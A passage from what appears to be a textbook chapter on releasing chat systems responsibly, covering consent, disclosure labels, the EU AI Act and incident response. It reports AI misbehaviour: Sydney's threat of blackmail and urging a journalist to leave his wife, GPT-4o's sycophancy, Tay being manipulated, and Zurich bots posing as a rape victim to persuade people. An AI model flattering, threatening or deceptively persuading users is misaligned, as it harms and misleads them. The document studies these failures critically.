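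The objection fails if the risk falls mainly on certain people. If all 100 deaths occur among the 2% of users who were already in danger, their risk is 1 in 2,000, which they would have good reason to refuse for a little comfort. The company would have to protect them, keep them out, or show that they benefit enough to make the risk worth taking. Keeping them out is not always kind, since someone in despair may have nobody else to talk to. A rights view doesn't settle that case easily, because the same person faces the danger and gets the comfort.

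#### Treating the release as an experiment

Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for a responsible experiment with a new technology, drawing on the ethics of medical research. Several apply directly to the chatbot:

- The company has no other reasonable way to learn what it needs to know, so it should finish simulated tests and small trials first.
- It contains the risks, monitors what happens, and increases the number of users deliberately.
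- It is able and willing to change or stop the release.
- It informs the people taking part and lets them withdraw.
- Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or stand to benefit particularly.
- A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment.
- The company can reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it.

By these conditions, OpenAI did fairly well with GPT-2. It increased access deliberately and studied the risks at each step, although it could not have recalled the model. It did worse with ChatGPT, because it did not limit access to a small number of users and most teachers and pupils had no say.

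Withdrawal is a particular problem with companion chatbots. A user who has become dependent on one can't simply walk away, and if the company stops the experiment, losing the companion may itself cause distress. Before anyone becomes attached to the chatbot, the company should therefore plan how to end the service. It could also appoint an independent committee, as medical trials do, to review results as they come in and recommend stopping if necessary.

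Democratic approval is the hardest of Van de Poel's conditions to meet, since most countries have no body that approves chatbots. The conditions are also hard to weigh against one another, and a company could satisfy most of them and still disagree with its critics about the rest.

#### Where the three views agree

On all three views, the company should add the helpline, because it saves lives and costs very little. All three also support a small start with close monitoring. On the aggregate view the company needs to find out whether the comfort is real, on the rights view it needs to know who is in danger, and van de Poel requires both containment and learning. None of them supports opening the chatbot to 10 million people before the company adds the helpline.

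They disagree about the daily limit, long delays and whether the company may approve its own release. These disagreements matter less at first. The company could start with perhaps 10,000 adults, offer extra support to those at risk and follow everyone for several months, including people who stop using the chatbot. Deaths would probably be too rare to show up in such a trial, so the company would have to look for earlier signs of danger, such as replies that encourage self-harm or users who stop seeing their friends. It would also have to decide in advance how many of these would stop it from admitting more people.

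## Telling users what they are talking to and where it fails

Each of the 10,000 adults in a companion chatbot's first trial could read a consent form and ask someone about it. People who open a public chat system also have to decide whether to use it and for what, but they usually get one line of small print.

To decide sensibly, users may need to know that they are talking to a machine, what it gets wrong, what happens to the conversation, which known risks apply to them, and when the model changes. A user who knows one of these things may not know the others. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT knows it is a machine, for example, but probably far fewer could say who might read what they type.

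### What informed consent would require

In medicine, informed consent requires that patients be given the relevant information, understand it, be capable of deciding and be free to refuse. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, apply this legal idea to social robots, which may smile or hesitate as a person would. They argue that even a well-informed user may be unable to make a meaningful choice, because lifelike behaviour triggers social instincts that are hard to resist. They think physical robots trigger these instincts more strongly than characters on a screen do, so the argument is weaker for chatbots.

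| What the user needs to know | What informed consent would require | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a machine | A notice before the first exchange, and a truthful answer whenever the user asks | A support bot has a human name and photograph |
| What it gets wrong | The kinds of error likely in this task, how common they are, and how to check | One sentence covers recipes and overdoses alike |
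| What happens to the conversation | Who can read it, how long the company keeps it, whether it trains later models, and a real chance to say no | The company trains on chats until the user finds the setting |
| Which known risks apply to them | A description in which people at risk would recognise themselves | The results are in a technical report |
| When the model changes | Warning of changes to its tone, memory or safeguards, and time to object or leave | Users find out when it starts behaving differently |

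A company may be unable to keep a promise about data for reasons outside its control. OpenAI had told users that it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court ordered it to keep them because *The New York Times* was suing it over copyright. OpenAI's policy allowed for legal exceptions, but few users who deleted a private chat are likely to have considered that a newspaper's lawsuit could prevent its erasure.

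Warning people about risks that apply to them is also awkward. A company that wanted to warn only users prone to mania would have to analyse conversations to identify them. It could instead tell everyone that long conversations have gone badly for some people with a history of mania or psychosis, and let readers decide whether that describes them. But people having a manic episode may be the least likely to recognise that it does.

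Changes to a system matter most to people who have become attached to it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for a "virtual companion", despite knowing it was not human. Berzuk and colleagues report that when the companion app Replika stopped engaging in erotic conversation in 2023, the outcry was so severe that the company posted information about suicide prevention. The company later restored the feature for users whose relationships had begun before the change.

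### ChatGPT's launch post

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a post that opened by listing what it could do: answer follow-up questions, admit its mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. The third paragraph ended with an invitation to try it. In the version still online, the limitations start about 400 words later, after a sample conversation about computer code and a technical account of the training. OpenAI listed five:

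- ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical.
- A slight change of wording could change its answer.
- It was often long-winded and overused certain phrases.
- It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.
- It sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias, and the content filter would make mistakes.

This list was fairly candid. The tendency to guess, for instance, is a serious fault in a system that people consult about their health, since they often leave out important symptoms. OpenAI also explained that it could not easily stop the wrong answers because its training had no source of truth to check replies against, and a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly.

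But readers needed some knowledge of machine learning to follow that explanation. The post gave no error rates and didn't mention medical or legal questions or who might read the conversations. Its opening claim that ChatGPT could reject inappropriate requests also sounded more reassuring than the later admission that it sometimes didn't.

Raicu criticised OpenAI for placing ChatGPT's limits after several buttons inviting readers to try it, and suggested that OpenAI could have introduced it as a model "optimized for dialogue—not for accuracy or for good writing". Two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI put a weakness near the top of its post about a tool for detecting AI-written text. The second paragraph began, in bold, "Our classifier is not fully reliable."

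In OpenAI's defence, many users never saw the launch post, and the product itself informed users better. ChatGPT's opening screen warned that it might occasionally give incorrect information or produce harmful instructions or biased content, and that it knew little about events after 2021. A notice asked new users not to share sensitive information, because OpenAI's trainers might review their conversations.

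OpenAI had warned people about the right fault, but the word "occasionally" understated how common it was, at least in programming. By 5 December Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned answers written by ChatGPT because too few of them were correct. A blunter opening might not have protected schools, since a pupil who needs an essay by the morning may not mind that the model wasn't built for good writing.

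### What users see now and what developers publish

ChatGPT and Gemini now show a short warning at the bottom of the chat, along the lines of "AI can make mistakes". The details are in the system card, so a parent who read only the warning would not learn, for example, that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content.

The 2022 opening screen warned users about harmful instructions, bias and out-of-date knowledge, so it was in some ways more informative than today's footer. System cards now tell users far more than the 2022 launch post did, but hardly any users will read one. The card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long and would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page.

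System cards are still useful because journalists and researchers read them on everyone else's behalf, which is how Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable came to light. But most products lack a page in plain language with the few test results that should change what a user does.

Many smaller developers don't publish a system card. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in.

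The large companies have become less open too, by one measure. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41 across 13 companies, with IBM highest.

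The researchers had changed the indicators and made several harder to meet. They also scored xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney for the first time. The average would probably have moved even if no company had changed its habits, so the 18-point fall is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy. But adding new companies can't explain why scores fell at companies already in the index. Meta went from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

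Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Information about use and effects matters most to users, because nobody can tell them which risks they face if the company doesn't publish who has been harmed.

### Telling people that the speaker is a machine

Researchers often report the results of disclosure experiments in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

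In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students exchanged answers to personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The replies came either from real students or from a Google model playing invented students. When participants believed every partner was human, those who discussed emotional subjects felt closer to the AI than to the real people (4.48 against 3.85 on the closeness scale), apparently because the AI revealed more about "itself".

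The researchers also told 334 of the participants either that their partner was an AI or that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI rated their closeness at 3.72, compared with 4.17 for those who thought it was a person, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI group also wrote shorter answers, but they still felt about a point closer to their partner at the end than at the start, so the label reduced closeness without preventing it. The result may not hold for a lonely person who has used a companion chatbot for months, because the researchers excluded people with mental health problems and prepared all the replies in advance.

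Labels have a similar effect on medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less empathetic (by 0.27) if they believed it came from an AI rather than a human. That comparison involved 700 people. Crediting a human and an AI together lowered the ratings just as much. Such labels may not improve safety, because they make people trust good advice less as well as bad advice.

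Telling users they are talking to an AI needn't take away the benefits of the conversation. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when the researchers labelled both correctly.

#### When people already know

A label seems to do very little when it tells people something they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a government policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

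On a 100-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but nearly 30% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

Revealing the chatbot's purpose cut the shift to 6.3 points, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People argued back more and thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the purpose from that of learning about the order to conceal it, which would make most people suspicious. The effect might also fade after people had seen many such notices.

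Exposing a chatbot's manipulative tactics can have an even larger effect on trust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), users whose interface exposed these tactics rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 for users without it (a difference of 0.84 standard deviations). Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so a bad system may damage the reputation of other systems more than an honest warning about it does.

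Disclosure can also put honest companies and people at a disadvantage. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they revealed that they had used AI. A company that labels its support bot may therefore look worse than a rival that leaves its bot unlabelled, which is a good reason to make labels compulsory for both.

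### Warnings about medical answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning than the usual footer would help people who ask an AI about their health. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the footer alone or a series of cards before the chat. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or health risks, with or without an explanation of how language models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

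People who had seen the cards trusted the AI less than people who saw only the footer, averaging 2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the people who saw the cards trusted the AI less than the average person in the footer group. Cards about health reduced trust by 0.26 more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

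The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on an AI. Confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't test whether anyone became better at telling a sound answer from a dangerous one, so people may just have become warier of all answers.

The cards reduced people's preference for AI over a web search for medical questions (by 0.29 standard deviations) and for help with living with a condition (by 0.30), but made no significant difference for emotional companionship. Everyone in the experiment saw at least the footer, so the results can't show whether the footer itself helps.

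In a much smaller study, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about medicine, finance and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner or not at all. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for bold type, which suggests that the question was a poor measure of influence. Todkar also found that some people took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more because of it.

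### Why a longer notice can inform less

Each item added to a notice competes with the others for attention. Suppose 80% of the people who read one item go on to the next. Of those who start, the share who reach item $k$ is

$$0.8^{\,k-1}$$

A warning about overdoses would reach 80% of users if it were listed second, but only 13% if it were listed tenth. A company that discloses more by adding eight minor warnings above it, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, would therefore inform fewer people about the danger that matters most.

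A warning that never changes has a different fault, which is that it can't help anyone tell good answers from bad. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that it carries a warning, is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{warning})}$$

If every answer carries the same warning, the warning is as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart. If 5% of answers are wrong, the user can still only assume that any given answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. But if the system puts a warning on only a tenth of its answers, and these include half of the wrong ones, an answer with a warning has a 25% chance of being wrong, and one without has about a 3% chance.

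Warnings on individual answers only work if the system can identify which answers are doubtful, and users may wrongly treat answers without a warning as guaranteed. Still, a specific warning at the right moment is probably more useful than a long one at the start. After a question about painkillers, the system could point out that the answer doesn't take the user's other medicines into account, so the user knows what is missing and what to do about it.

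People also differ in how much a detailed notice helps them. In Zhou and colleagues' exploratory analysis, people who knew more about AI, and so arguably needed the notice least, were more confident in their decisions after seeing the detailed cards than after seeing the footer alone. People who knew less lost more trust without becoming more confident, and people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident.

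### Repeated reminders to lonely or distressed users

Some governments now require chatbots to keep reminding users that they aren't talking to a human. New York requires this at least every three hours, according to Michigan State University (2026). The reminders are meant to make users less attached to the chatbot.

*Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue against relying on such reminders. They point out that people with companion chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine. Many confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it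 is meant to weaken.

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also hurt them. Some are already sad that the companion who comforts them isn't real, and a reminder when they are distressed may make them feel more alone. Campos-Castillo raises a worse possibility, that a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. One young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message.

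There is reasonable evidence that knowing a chatbot is artificial doesn't prevent attachment to it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Users described guilt, obligation and grief even though they knew the AI was artificial. People who post about such things are not typical users, but their posts show that users can suffer despite knowing what they are talking to.

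The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned lonely or distressed people to get repeated reminders or none. The label Kleinert and colleagues tested reduced closeness a little, as lawmakers would hope, but the participants were healthy students talking to a stranger. A useful trial would run for weeks, vary the timing of the reminders and measure loneliness and distress as well as attachment, with clinicians ready to step in.

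*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) goes further and suggests that it may be better not to intervene when users think an AI may have a mind. That seems risky for someone who is losing touch with reality, since the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs often implied that they were sentient. A developer can partly avoid both dangers by training the system never to claim to be human and to answer truthfully when asked, without interrupting someone who is crying to remind them that it is an AI.

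### Bots that posed as people

Those users at least knew that they had opened a chatbot. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. He then let bots running the model post on the board. They wrote about 30,000 messages in a few days, and nobody told the people replying that they were arguing with software.

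Some users grew suspicious because so many posts came from an account that appeared to be in the Seychelles. Others insisted that a real person was behind it. Even after Kilcher had stopped the bots, users kept accusing one another of being bots, so real people also lost some credibility because of the deception.

Kilcher called it a prank and argued that the board was already so vile that the bots could hardly have made it worse. Critics replied that no ethics committee would have approved an experiment that exposed unsuspecting people, some of them possibly teenagers, to automated abuse. Kilcher also put the model online, where people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face blocked access.

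#### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The Zurich researchers had a more serious purpose, which was to test how well AI could persuade people in a real debate. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI. The bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, the researchers first had another model guess the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their past posts.

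The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. The researchers argued that people would have behaved differently if they had known, that a person had checked every comment, and that the public needed to learn about the danger. In their draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did. After the protests, they decided not to publish the paper.

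Researchers can study persuasion with people who have agreed to take part, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with 1,500 participants, although announcing the bots on r/changemyview would have changed that experiment. Kleinert and colleagues deceived some participants about who had written the replies, but those participants had signed up for a study and learned the truth at the end. The users of r/changemyview had agreed to hear opposing views from people, and some confided in a "rape victim" who didn't exist. The false life stories also weaken the result, because it is hard to tell how much of the persuasion came from them and how much from the AI's arguments.

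### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires some of this disclosure. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. The table omits several exceptions for the police.

| Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots | That the person is dealing with an AI | It is obvious from the circumstances |
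| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | That the output is artificial, through a mark that software can read | Routine editing, such as correcting spelling |
| Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by physical traits | That the system is in use | Mostly for the police |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | That AI generated or altered the content | Text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for; art and satire need only a discreet notice |

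People must get this information clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or content. The exception for obvious cases means ChatGPT's own website may need no special notice, while a shop's support bot called Emma probably does. The exception fits the experiments fairly well, since a label had no detectable effect on people who already knew.

The dates have caused some confusion because the EU amended the Act just before Article 50 took effect. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed other parts of the Act, but most of Article 50 still began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the only delay is to the requirement for machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market by that date. The law firm Sidley gives the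 deadline for those systems as 2 December 2026, based on the EU institutions' provisional agreement.

Breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. Companies can also follow a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

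Article 50 might not have stopped the Zurich experiment even if it had applied in 2025, because the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 50 requires providers to tell users that a chatbot is a machine, but not what its purpose is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest requiring disclosure of purpose as well, modeled on the EU's rules that political advertisements must name their sponsors. They add that this duty would have to be binding and open to audit, since a campaign hiding its aims could also write a misleading notice.

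## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a released system

A notice can warn users only about faults the developer knows of, and people start finding others as soon as a chat system is public. The developer then has to learn about these faults, decide which are urgent, correct them and sometimes withdraw the system.

### From a report to a correction

Most systems have a thumbs-down button or a form for reporting a bad reply. People who don't use the product also need a way to report problems, since a teacher or a user's sister may be the first to notice one. Reports can reveal faults that nobody was looking for, but they don't show how common a fault is, because many people who get a bad reply just close the page. So developers also need to check a random sample of conversations.

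When a serious report comes in, staff try to reproduce the fault by sending the same message many times, along with variations on it. They also search recent conversations for similar replies, because a single complaint may come from a fault that affects thousands of people. They can then rank the incident by severity and spread. A reply that gives one suicidal person a method needs immediate attention, because the system may soon give it to someone else, while a wrong football score can wait a few days even if a million people see it.

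The developer then chooses a response. One option is a rollback, which means replacing the released version with an earlier one.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or a filter | The fault has a recognisable trigger and needs a fix within hours | Users can often get round it, and it may block harmless requests |
| Restrict the system | One feature, age group or length of conversation causes the trouble | People who used it safely lose it too |
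| Roll back | A recent update caused the fault | The earlier version's own faults return |
| Shut it down | The harm is severe and nobody knows how to contain it | Everyone loses the service, including people who rely on it |

A quick, partial fix is often worth making before a complete one is ready. Suppose a fault seriously harms ten people a day and a rollback takes 24 hours. If the developer only rolls back, the fault harms ten more people. If the developer first spends two hours writing a new system prompt that prevents 70% of the cases, the number falls to between three and four.

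After correcting or withdrawing a system, the developer tells users what happened and publishes the cause so that other companies can check their own systems. If a chat system recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine to 500 people, most of them would probably never see a blog post about it. The developer knows which accounts got the advice, so it should message them directly.

### BlenderBot 3, a release designed to learn from its users

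On 5 August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States, partly to study how a system could improve through public use. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a short menu of reasons, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and the chatbot apologised. Users could also untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

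*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users gave a thumbs down to about 2.2% of the replies and marked 0.1% as inappropriate. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of replies considered 1.1% inappropriate, so Meta would have badly underestimated the problem if it had counted only complaints. The crowdworkers also rated as good 46% of the replies that users had marked inappropriate.

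The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this definition, 26% of conversations were adversarial, and the researchers put the share of adversarial participants at about 30%. They acknowledge that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary, and some of these people were probably just curious about what the chatbot would do. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in the rest.

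Hostile users can also corrupt the feedback used to train a model. Shuster and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model had an error rate of 4% when trained on feedback from helpful users, and 31% when half the users were trolls. Removing both suspicious examples and everything from consistently unreliable users worked best, lowering the error rate to 12%.

Meta used the BlenderBot 3 data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Training a small version of the chatbot on everything people had typed made it worse. It worked much better to have a reward model label the chatbot's old replies as good or bad, then train the chatbot to produce more good replies and fewer bad ones. In the final evaluation, people rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

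This training improved the small version's replies on average, raising its quality score from 83% to 90%, but its safety score in the most hostile conversations fell from 64% to 60%. The researchers then taught it a stock reply for such conversations. Safety rose to 99%, but quality fell to 40%, apparently because the chatbot also used the stock reply when nothing was wrong. They solved this by varying the wording and training the chatbot not to change the subject in harmless conversations. A developer that had checked only whether the original fault was gone would have missed the fall in quality.

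### Tay, Sydney and GPT-4o

Three well-known failures show how differently a correction can go. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) explains what happened to Tay, the company's Twitter chatbot. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) discusses the Bing search engine's chat feature, internally code-named Sydney. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

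| | Tay, March 2016 | Sydney, February 2023 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Users exploited a weakness that Microsoft had not prepared for | In long chats, the model lost track of the questions and copied the user's tone | Several changes to training together made the model flatter users |
| How people noticed | Tay posted abuse in public | Users and journalists published hostile and lovelorn replies | Users complained, and OpenAI monitored early use |
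| First correction | Shutdown after about 16 hours | A limit of five exchanges per chat, ten days after launch | A new system prompt, two days after the update reached everyone |
| What followed | Microsoft never relaunched Tay | Microsoft raised the limit over several months | OpenAI finished a rollback two days later |
| What the developer admitted | A "critical oversight" | People used the chat in a way it "didn't fully envision" | It had launched despite its testers' doubts, which was "the wrong call" |

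Microsoft had added filters to Tay, stress-tested it and tested it with varied groups of users before releasing it. The company took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack on Tay but didn't describe the weakness it exploited. According to news reports, users could make Tay repeat whatever they typed. Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate such attacks. Five days later it accidentally put Tay online during testing, and had to take it down again after another burst of strange tweets.

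Sydney took longer to correct, despite an early warning. In November 2022, a user of a test version reported on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving, and quoted it as replying that nobody would listen to the complaint. Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023. In a two-hour conversation, Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him.

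In a post after the first week, Microsoft described such replies as not "in line with our designed tone", which understates the seriousness of a threat of blackmail. It also reported that 71% of the ratings for Bing's AI answers were positive, but a system can receive mostly positive ratings and still produce a few hundred frightening replies.

Two days after that post, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 per day. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft wrote that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap was a crude but quick response to a cause that Microsoft could identify. Users soon asked for longer chats. In *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft attributed the cap to a "handful of cases" and said its staff would not typically find such long chats in testing. By 1 June the limit was 30 exchanges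 per chat, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft argued that it had opened Bing to a limited group to find unusual uses such as two-hour conversations. That is a fair defence of a small preview, and Microsoft did find the fault before most people had access. But testers could have held conversations that long before the preview without any special equipment, and someone had already complained.

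GPT-4o's sycophancy was harder to see because many people liked it. In small trials, users seemed to prefer the new version, and the results of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. None of the tests OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' ratings instead. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training, which it believes made the model more agreeable.

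OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough of the model's behavior to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. This was a fast response for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it had not announced the update, so people who noticed ChatGPT praising their ideas more than usual that weekend had no reason to suspect that the software had changed.

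The three faults also differed in who could see them. Tay insulted people publicly on Twitter, so Microsoft knew within hours. ChatGPT's conversations are private, and users are unlikely to click thumbs down on a response that flatters them. Complaints therefore reveal abuse fairly well but flattery poorly, so developers have to look for flattery deliberately.

The quality of the explanations varied too. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o "relatively thin". Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared the second post to a good engineering report on an outage. It gave a timeline, described how OpenAI trains and reviews updates, and identified the decision that had gone wrong. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, and to announce even small updates. The post did not estimate how many people the update had harmed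 or explain how outsiders could check that OpenAI kept its promises. OpenAI did keep one of them within months, when it included tests for sycophancy in the GPT-5 system card.

### Reading conversations and keeping them private

To find the faults that users don't report, a person or a program has to read what users write. Many people tell a chat system things they haven't told their family, and they may stop if they think an employee is reading. Those who stop may be the ones in most danger, and some might switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

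A developer can reduce the intrusion by letting software scan conversations and showing human reviewers only the ones it flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a system, in which trained reviewers with limited access read flagged messages in context. To measure what the software misses, reviewers also need a random sample of conversations, ideally taken from users who have agreed and stripped of identifying details. People who discuss the most sensitive subjects are probably the least likely to agree, so the sample will underrepresent them.

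Removing names works for measuring faults but not for preventing a particular suicide or murder, because the developer can't warn anyone about a person it can't identify.

#### When a therapist must warn someone

In 1969 a student at the University of California told a therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly held the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. Many US states now have a similar rule.

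Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) draws the same contrast for suicide. A 29-year-old woman asked ChatGPT to help her write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die, but it did not alert anyone, whereas a human therapist would have had to report the danger.

The comparison with therapists has limits, though. A therapist has met the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and some of them write about violence only for fiction. Suppose 100 users are planning an attack in a given week, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users, or about 12,000 innocent people. Even if reviewers dismissed 99% of those false alarms and kept every real case, the company would report 120 innocent people to the police each week along with the 90 who were planning attacks.

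#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities about her descriptions of gun violence and decided not to.

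O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, why the company had not referred the account to the police. Software had detected the account, but the people who reviewed it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

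The letter also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police published her name. A company that bans a user without making a referral can therefore lose track of that person while nobody else starts monitoring them.

It is easy to write a rule that would have caught a known attacker, so judging the new criteria also requires knowing how many harmless people they would catch. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to review a year of flagged cases using the new criteria. The review could provide that number, if OpenAI publishes it.

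British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reporting users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that a duty to report at a low threshold would push companies towards more surveillance and expose users to police investigations. The same logic could apply to emails and documents stored online. Geist would first require companies to publish their criteria for referring users to the police and disclose each year how many they had referred. If those criteria proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

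Geist's order seems right, because nobody can set a sensible threshold without knowing what results the current one produces. But publication alone leaves each company to choose its own threshold, and a person threatened by a user has no say in which chat system that user picks. So a common standard would still be worth having once the figures exist.

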